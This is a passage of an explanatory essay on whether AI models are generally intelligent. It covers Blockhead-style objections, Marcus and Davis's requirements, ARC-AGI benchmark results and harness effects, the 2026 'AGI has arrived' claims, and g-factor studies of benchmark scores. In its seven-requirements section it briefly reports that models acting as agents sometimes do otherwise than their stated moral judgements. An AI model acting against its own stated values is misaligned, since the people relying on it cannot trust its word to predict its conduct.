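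The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that good answers can't be enough to establish intelligence. A program that only looked up replies in a table listing every possible typed conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply to each, would converse as well as a person, but no one would call it intelligent. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981, and it is now called "Blockhead". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, point out that the objection applies to any test that considers only behaviour, as most intelligence tests do.

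The usual answer is that nobody could build the table. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, works out its size for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. There are

10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

possible conversations, and each reply takes about 1,300 bits, so the table needs roughly 10⁴⁰³ bits. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 32 bits each, come to about 5.6 × 10¹² bits. A model that small can't be storing its conversations one by one, so it must have shorter methods that each cover many cases. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, draws attention to the rate of growth. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and a sceptic who wants to rule out every possible machine would have to show that no program can do much better.

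Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter. He argues that the table shows that an unintelligent thing could produce the right behaviour, and that language models show that such a thing needn't be bigger than the universe. He is right about the table, but his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

Choi also defines a system as memorising if its description has to grow with the number of answers it gives, and as knowing if a description of fixed size covers an unlimited number of them. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has to be extended to answer 13 × 12, while a short program can multiply numbers of any length. This definition makes clear what it means for a model to have learned a method. Meeting it doesn't establish general intelligence, since by this standard the short program knows only multiplication. A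 real model may also combine memorising and knowing, storing answers to common questions and using general methods for the rest.

Maudlin's better argument is about background knowledge. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that something is fruit. If you learned that people had been making convincing imitations, you would look harder, and that wouldn't be bias. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, makes a stronger claim. He writes that when we call people intelligent, we have no other explanation of their behaviour, but we can explain what language models do by the statistical prediction of text. He argues that establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism can't fully account for a model's behaviour.

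No machine could meet that demand, because some mechanism fully accounts for everything a computer does. Vannacci's test therefore rules out the AGI that he says is possible in principle. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the general point with a piano, which is a collection of hammers striking strings but can still produce harmony. We can also know that developers trained a model to predict text without knowing what methods it learned. Bergen says that the field doesn't understand why its own systems work.

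What survives is that the same behaviour can be strong evidence from one source and weak evidence from another. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

P(the system passes, if it is generally intelligent) / P(the system passes, if it is not)

Suppose a generally intelligent model would pass a certain law exam 90% of the time, and a model without general intelligence would pass 50% of the time because its developers had trained it on thousands of similar questions. A pass is then 1.8 times as likely from a generally intelligent model, so someone who began at even odds should be about 64% confident that the model is generally intelligent after seeing it pass. If the questions were of an entirely new kind, and a model without general intelligence would pass only 1% of the time, a pass would be 90 times as likely, and the same person should be about 99% confident. These figures are invented,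 and one exam would never justify 99% confidence in practice, but they show why both sides care so much about training data.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge that a person who passes a medical exam almost certainly has many related abilities, but that a model trained narrowly for the exam may not. Salvaggio (2026) goes further in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, arguing that it is circular to build a system to produce human-sounding language and then take that language as the sign of intelligence. This is a good reason to discount Turing tests, but a weaker reason to discount working computer programs or valid proofs, because their correctness doesn't depend on sounding human.

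Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to the San Diego group in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), adding evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. In one experiment, people and language models rated how reliable news sources were. The ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models gave confident answers. This is still a difference in behaviour, though, and the researchers found it by testing more carefully, so it supports improving behavioural tests more than giving them up.

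Neither strange failures nor impressive successes settle whether a model is generally intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that general intelligence is a matter of degree along very many dimensions. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score shows little about a model's other abilities. Such scores may go with wider ability in humans, but we can't assume the same of a system built so differently.

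### Autonomy, bodies, learning and creativity

Other critics accept the evidence from behaviour but say that something else is missing. The San Diego group concedes that language models don't form goals of their own or start work unprompted. It replies that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a thing that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, finds this reply too hasty because he thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. A contributor at Leiter Reports adds that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so a system that can't work out what is worth doing has only a set of skills for someone else to choose from.

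Choosing intermediate goals is an ability, while wanting something for oneself looks more like a motive. A junior lawyer who never chooses her own cases but works out for herself how to win them is using plenty of general intelligence. Current models can choose intermediate goals to some extent. Another contributor at Leiter Reports notes that reasoning models set themselves subgoals, drop them when they lead nowhere, and go back. Companies have good safety reasons not to build models that want things for themselves, and the absence of such wants doesn't show that a model's abilities are narrow.

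The San Diego group argues that general intelligence does not require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner answers that Hawking was still an embodied human being. Hawking also spent his childhood learning through his body, which matters to critics who think that abstract thought grows out of touch and movement. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* makes that case from developmental psychology. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, points out that the group is inconsistent, because it defines AGI as doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do and then calls it "anthropocentric" to count the ones that need a body. The group could avoid this by limiting its definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. If learning without a body leaves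 gaps in understanding space or people, tests of those subjects should reveal them.

Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet; it would have read far less than we have and would reason better. The San Diego group replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is a good reply when judging how well a model does tasks it has learned, but a poor one when predicting how it will handle a job with only twenty examples, because the result then depends on how efficiently it learns.

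Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, has used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and says that it only does what he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark. Few people could match a leading researcher at his own work, so this standard is well above ordinary human ability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues made a related argument about AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which they thought mostly recombined known techniques. The Decoder later reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, which mathematicians had failed to settle for eighty years. Current models may still lack some kind of creativity, but they can find results that experts have missed.

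### Marcus and Davis's seven requirements

In their 2021 reply to the Stanford report, Marcus and Davis listed seven things that a general intelligence needs. The list is a useful check because they wrote it before chat models existed and did not expect models like GPT-3 to satisfy it. The scores below, out of ten, come from Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment of GPT-5.

1. **A running model of the world.** A system should keep track of what is in the house, or of everything that has happened so far in a film. GPT-5 scored 4 for working memory and 0 for storing new long-term memories. The harness can make up much of the difference. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Partly met, with help from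 outside the model.

2. **Knowledge that it can use.** Someone who knows that most people in Warsaw speak Polish can infer that Lech from Warsaw probably does. GPT-5 scored 9 for general knowledge but only 4 for recall, which includes not inventing facts. Mostly met, though not dependably.

3. **Relations between things.** A system that watches someone mix two juices and drink them should realise that the person is no longer thirsty. The chat models that Delisle and Perona tested failed most of the CompoSET puzzles, and the largest Qwen3-VL fell short of people on video. On these results the requirement is only partly met.

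4. **Compositionality.** This means understanding a whole from its parts. If a woman went up a mountain and came down with a diamond, she probably now has a diamond. GPT-5 scored 10 for reading and writing, which includes comprehension. Met in text, and less securely in pictures.

5. **Common sense about time, space, causes and other minds.** *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models pass false-belief tests, which ask, for example, where a person will look for something that was moved while she was out. Small changes to such tests can still lead models astray. Partly met.

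6. **Reasoning from what it knows.** If the juice isn't poisonous, drinking it won't kill you. GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 7 for unfamiliar problems, and a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Met, and in mathematics far exceeded.

7. **Human values.** Marcus and Davis wanted a capacity to represent and reason about them, so that a medical chatbot wouldn't recommend suicide. *Agentic Large Language Models* finds that models reproduce people's average moral judgements, but that what they say sometimes differs from what they do when they act as agents. Met for reasoning about values, and only partly for acting on them.

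This is a large change since GPT-3, and the remaining objection is mostly Marcus and Davis's complaint about reliability. The evidence is also uneven, since it comes from different models and the scores for GPT-5 are more than a year old.

### How much support versatility gives

A versatile model of 2026 has a better claim to general intelligence than CLIP or GPT-3 had, because it meets more of these requirements and at a higher level. The evidence from versatility is still a matter of degree, and it is stronger when the tasks are more varied, the pass mark is higher, and the developers have done less to prepare the model for them.

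If the last condition is taken to its limit, versatility becomes the ability to acquire new skills. The second premise is then almost true by definition, at least for anyone who follows Chollet or Legg and Hutter, since they more or less define intelligence as learning many unfamiliar tasks. The first premise becomes the hard one to establish, because it requires showing that the tasks were new to the model.

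## Testing whether a model can learn tasks it has not met

With enough training data, a developer can usually get a model to do well at a chosen task. François Chollet built his 2019 theory of intelligence around this problem. AI researchers had long compared machines with people at board games and video games, which measure skill. But a system can reach almost any level of skill through unlimited practice or knowledge that programmers build in, and still be useless at everything else.

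Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what a system knew at the start and how much practice it had, and it gives more weight to tasks unlike those the system has already met. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a card game, one after fifty practice games and the other after five million, they are equally skilled at the game, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

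People also use "intelligence" to mean things other than learning efficiently. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficient learning but agrees that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That weaker claim is still a reason to test how a model handles new tasks.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

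Chollet turned the idea into a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to draw the result for a new grid.

The format leaves little room for preparation. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), every task follows a different logic, and none requires language or facts about the world. People need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together, which children have by about age four. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

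The language model GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

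ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format but harder rules, which take people about 300 seconds to work out instead of 30. Models caught up again, and GPT-6 reached 95.0% in September 2026.

It isn't clear how much of this progress came from learning on the spot. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids written as numbers. In its reasoning, the model named the colour that each number stands for in ARC tasks, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. The paper concludes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on a great many similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the solutions, and repeat this millions of times.

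A small specialized model can also do fairly well on ARC. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and no general pretraining. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, although it can't write a sentence. So a good ARC score suggests general ability only if the system wasn't built for the test.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until she acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win, so she has to try things, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level is easy and teaches the basics. Later levels combine what she learned in earlier ones.

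The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers. The designers wanted the games to differ from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

ARC Prize counts the player's actions and compares them with a human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed that level on their first attempt. If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the model's count, the score for a level is

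S = (h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%, and a model that takes twice as many as people gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% therefore does much better than a typical person.

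### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize released the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. People were already using such models for programming, research and office work, but being used for many tasks had not made the models able to learn these games.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examines 160 recorded attempts by these two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. The models often noticed what a key did without seeing what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, so its broad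 knowledge hindered it. Models could also win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished one first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then failed the second because it kept to that theory.

Scores rose quickly after that. The table draws on ARC Prize's *Results* and its reports on individual models. The next part explains why the harness column matters so much.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
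|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% | OpenAI's adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% | not stated |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% | not stated |
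| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | not stated |

ARC Prize's combined results list does not show which harness produced each result, and according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a result may come from either harness. The scores near 100% in November may therefore depend on adapters like OpenAI's.

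### What the adapter kept

In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model gets the current picture and the record of the game, chooses an action, and can write notes for its next turn. In July OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly under these conditions, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each turn the model had to work out the game again from its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so the model lost its early moves.

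OpenAI ran the model again with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on private games with the standard harness and with OpenAI's adapter, which has both features. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting and 99.9% with the adapter at a slightly lower one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every setting. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% with the standard harness. That run can have had little private reasoning to keep, so better handling of the conversation's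 history probably accounts for most of the difference.

Was it the model that scored 99.9%, then, or the model together with the software around it? TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues for the larger system, and points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement, and the adapter alone can't explain Astra's result, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of help. (The public and private games differ in difficulty, so this last comparison is rough.)

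ARC Prize has good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it paid researchers to write harnesses for three public games, then tested them on the other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The harness contained its designers' insight into some games, and that insight did not carry over to the other game.

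OpenAI's adapter seems different in kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out software that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning meets these criteria because it contains nothing about the games.

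The comparison with people supports the same conclusion. A human player remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. If we wiped her memory after each move and left her only her notes, we would expect her to do worse, and we wouldn't consider the lower score the better measure of her intelligence. But she keeps her own memories, while the adapter's software stores the model's memories and decides when to summarise them. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with notes alone, and now reports both scores.

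The 99.9% score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in use, where OpenAI supplies the same settings. But it describes an assembled system, and a customer who calls the model without those settings shouldn't expect it. More elaborate software makes it even harder to separate the model's ability from the system's. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% with the standard harness, cleared every level with one from Nvidia. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game, it wrote a maze solver and later a program that predicted the guards' movements. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes that result to the model and its tools together.

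### Doing many tasks and learning new ones

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and Inkling 2 Small was about two points behind on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. Some of that gap could come from a difference in harnesses, since the results list doesn't include the harness used for either model.

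GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are easier to compare because ARC Prize ran both with the standard harness. They scored one point apart on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but 55 points apart on the games. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. A model can thus do many different, difficult things and still be slow to learn a simple game, at least when it can't retain its earlier reasoning.

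Two models can also have nearly the same average score across many tasks when one is much better at unfamiliar ones. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines tests of knowledge work, scientific programming and other abilities in its Intelligence Index. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives index scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although one of them was eight times better at the games.

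CLIP doesn't appear in any of these results because it cannot take the tests. ARC-AGI-1 requires the test-taker to draw a grid, and CLIP only scores how well a text fits a picture. Having a program list every possible answer for CLIP to score would be impractical, because even a three-by-three grid in ten colours has a billion possible answers, and CLIP would also need a sentence that describes the right one. In ARC-AGI-3, a program could pair each picture with sentences such as "press the left key" and play whichever move CLIP scored highest. But CLIP would give the same scores to the same picture every time, so the program would repeat a move however often it had failed.

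CLIP's obstacle is that it does not learn during play, not that it works with images. StochasticGoose won a 2025 preview competition with a score of 12.58%, using a small image network that learned during play which actions would change the picture. That network contained far less information about the world than CLIP, but it could change in response to what happened.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched Astra in early September 2026 and made its ARC-AGI-3 score a centrepiece of the launch. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might look back on Astra as the model that began AGI, though in the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. On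 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the chips such models run on and is a major partner of OpenAI.

ARC Prize had already said that Astra's result was a major milestone, but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It also repeated its warning from the launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and always respond to the same action in the same way.

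Others objected to the lack of a definition. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of what people mean by AGI, and that he expected to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term.

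On 10 September the AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, compared the evidence on Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These tests include Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers can't explain by its design; the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs people are paid for. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had set ten very different tasks and counted success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

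The comparison did not settle the claim, because many of these tests had not been run on Astra. For the imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

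OpenAI's own launch figures were much lower for ordinary work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work done on a computer. The next-best models listed scored 31.4% and 55.5%. OpenAI gave no human score for either test, so the figures don't show how far Astra was from a competent employee.

### Two readings of the same score

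A defender of Brockman and Huang could borrow ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When the benchmark came out, the best model scored half a per cent, and ARC Prize expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than people. A little over five months later Astra, using the adapter, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. Astra could not have memorised the games, because ARC Prize kept them private. By November models from Anthropic and Google were also above 97%. If a person did this with dozens of unfamiliar games, we would say that she learns very quickly.

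On this view, people who now ask for something harder are unfairly changing the standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes roughly this position. It points out that Marcus helped to write the ten-domain definition of AGI, then answered Huang with the ten requirements from his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Low scores on office work would then show that a model is generally intelligent but not yet very good at the work, as is true of most new employees.

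Sceptics can use the same definition but stress the words "any skill". ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set has 55 games, all with the same kind of screen and the same few controls, and each takes a person minutes. Learning a trade takes months, the goals are often unclear, and mistakes may not show for weeks. Earlier benchmarks also give reason for doubt, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% and 92.5% on two tests of learning new rules, then 7.8% when the format changed. Developers had also been able to study the public ARC-AGI-3 games since March, and could have trained their models on many similar ones. OpenAI states that the adapter's settings don't target the benchmark, but that statement doesn't cover the training.

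Measured efficiency also depends on what the test counts. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions but not what the model does between them. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about whether to call the best systems "AGI", because success at one kind of short game is too small a sample of the skills people can learn. But the defenders are right that something important changed in 2026. It is no longer plausible that the best systems can only repeat tasks they have practised, because a model that had only memorised old games would not work out the rules of a new one in fewer moves than a person. It is still unclear how far this ability extends beyond short games of this kind.

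Scores from a new benchmark's first days are more direct evidence of whether a model can learn unfamiliar tasks than later scores, because developers have not yet seen the format. On ARC-AGI-3, those early scores were all below 1%. If Astra's successors did well on the first day of a test that looks nothing like ARC-AGI-3's grids of coloured cells, that would be much stronger evidence that they are general learners than any further gain on ARC-AGI-3.

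## Testing whether scores on many tasks share a common factor

The games in ARC-AGI-3 test one kind of learning directly. Psychologists usually study general intelligence less directly, by giving many people many tests and checking whether the same people do well on all of them. They use the term to mean a correlation between abilities, regardless of how many abilities there are. Several researchers have now studied AI models in the same way.

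### General intelligence as a correlation

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in different subjects. Children who did well in Classics also tended to do well in French, mathematics and even telling musical notes apart. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the scores on two tests rise together in perfect step, 0 if they have no such relation, and negative if people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other.

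Psychologists have since found positive correlations between nearly all mental tests, a pattern they call the positive manifold. In people, these correlations average about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores.

Spearman believed that *g* was caused by what he called mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent processes, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. On this view, the factor summarises the scores but doesn't cause them. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical regularity, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity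 that would explain it. Psychologists broadly accept that the regularity exists but still disagree about whether the capacity does.

### From a table of scores to a factor

When researchers study AI this way, models take the place of people and benchmarks take the place of mental tests:

1. Make a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1.
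3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance shows how much of the table one dimension can summarise.

The simplest case is *K* tests that all correlate with one another at the same positive *r*. The best weights are then equal, and each is 1/√K, because the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The tests' own variances contribute 1 to the variance of the weighted sum, and the correlations between them contribute (K − 1)r. Since the total variance of the table is K,

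share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Four tests that correlate at 0.90 give (1 + 2.7)/4, or about 92%.

The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. With four unrelated tests, it is 25%. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.50, it is 62.5% with four tests and 54% with twelve. A large share from a handful of benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a common factor than it looks.

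### A strong factor among language models

The best-known study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face in March 2024. Many of the models were slight variations on one another, so they cut the list to 591, partly by removing models of the same size with similar names. They then compared the remaining models' scores on twelve tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

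Every correlation was positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, a larger share than in people. The formula above would give 75% for twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.73, but Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, which excludes variation specific to each test. They also included a smaller factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. They had expected four smaller factors, matching four human abilities, but a factor model with four did not fit the data.

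They suggest the factor is so strong partly because the tests are long and a model doesn't get tired. The battery was also narrower than those given to people, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. The twelve tests were mostly verbal, so their common factor can't show that verbal and spatial skill are correlated in models, as they are in people.

Other studies have found a dominant factor, though its size varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance in the data behind Epoch's capabilities index. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three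 factors instead of one, but it included only 29 models.

### Did the factor weaken after 2024?

Krakauer asked whether the factor changes as models develop. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores are missing. To compare models over time, he used the four benchmarks with the fewest missing scores, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The formula's column in this table is calculated from his average correlations.

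| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share by the formula | Share Krakauer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79.0% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 79.8% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57.3% | 64% |

The last period began when developers released reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer starts his explanation earlier. He argues that until about March 2024 all the large companies took the same approach, using bigger models and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Over the next six months they began to specialise, and the reasoning models then took this further.

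That may be true, but the 64% is very weak evidence for it because it comes from four models. Krakauer checked the earlier periods by shuffling the scores within each benchmark, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores still reached 64% or more about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a figure that high more often, and Krakauer says the test can't be applied to them. The strongest models had also come close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, and correlations tend to shrink when scores differ little.

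His comparison of the two middle periods is somewhat better. On a set of five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. A single factor passed the shuffling test in both periods, so it may have weakened but had not disappeared.

Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability for another, since most correlations turn negative once he removes the first component. Much of this effect follows mathematically from removing the component. When five tests have nearly equal weights in it, each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, so the correlations between tests must average about −1/4, close to the −0.24 he found. The pattern among the correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with difficult science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

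### Why scores can rise together

Release date is the most obvious explanation for a strong common factor. Suppose two older models score 20 and 30 on one test and 30 and 20 on another, while two newer models score 70 and 80 on the first and 80 and 70 on the second. Within each generation, the model that is better at one test is worse at the other. Yet the correlation across all four models is 0.92, because the newer ones are better at both.

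Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model scored above or below the line. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore inflated the factor but did not produce all of it.

Model size also affects how strongly scores on different tasks correlate. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of the number of parameters. By the formula, those averages correspond to shares of about 66% and 51%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. But about three-quarters of the average correlation remained, which suggests a more modest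 conclusion, though the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much training a model received.

Counting thousands of models can also give a false sense of precision. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and point out that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few original models, so they are far from independent observations. Ilić and Gignac's results hardly changed between their strictest selection and a looser one of 2,415 models, which suggests that near-copies did not create their factor. However, even 591 models may come from only a few dozen families.

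Models also learn from much the same internet text, and their developers know which benchmarks customers will look at. Epoch AI describes two explanations that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all.

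Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent explanation in its second component, which was only borderline significant. This component separated other companies' models from Anthropic's, which were strong at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. That difference looks like the result of one company's priorities.

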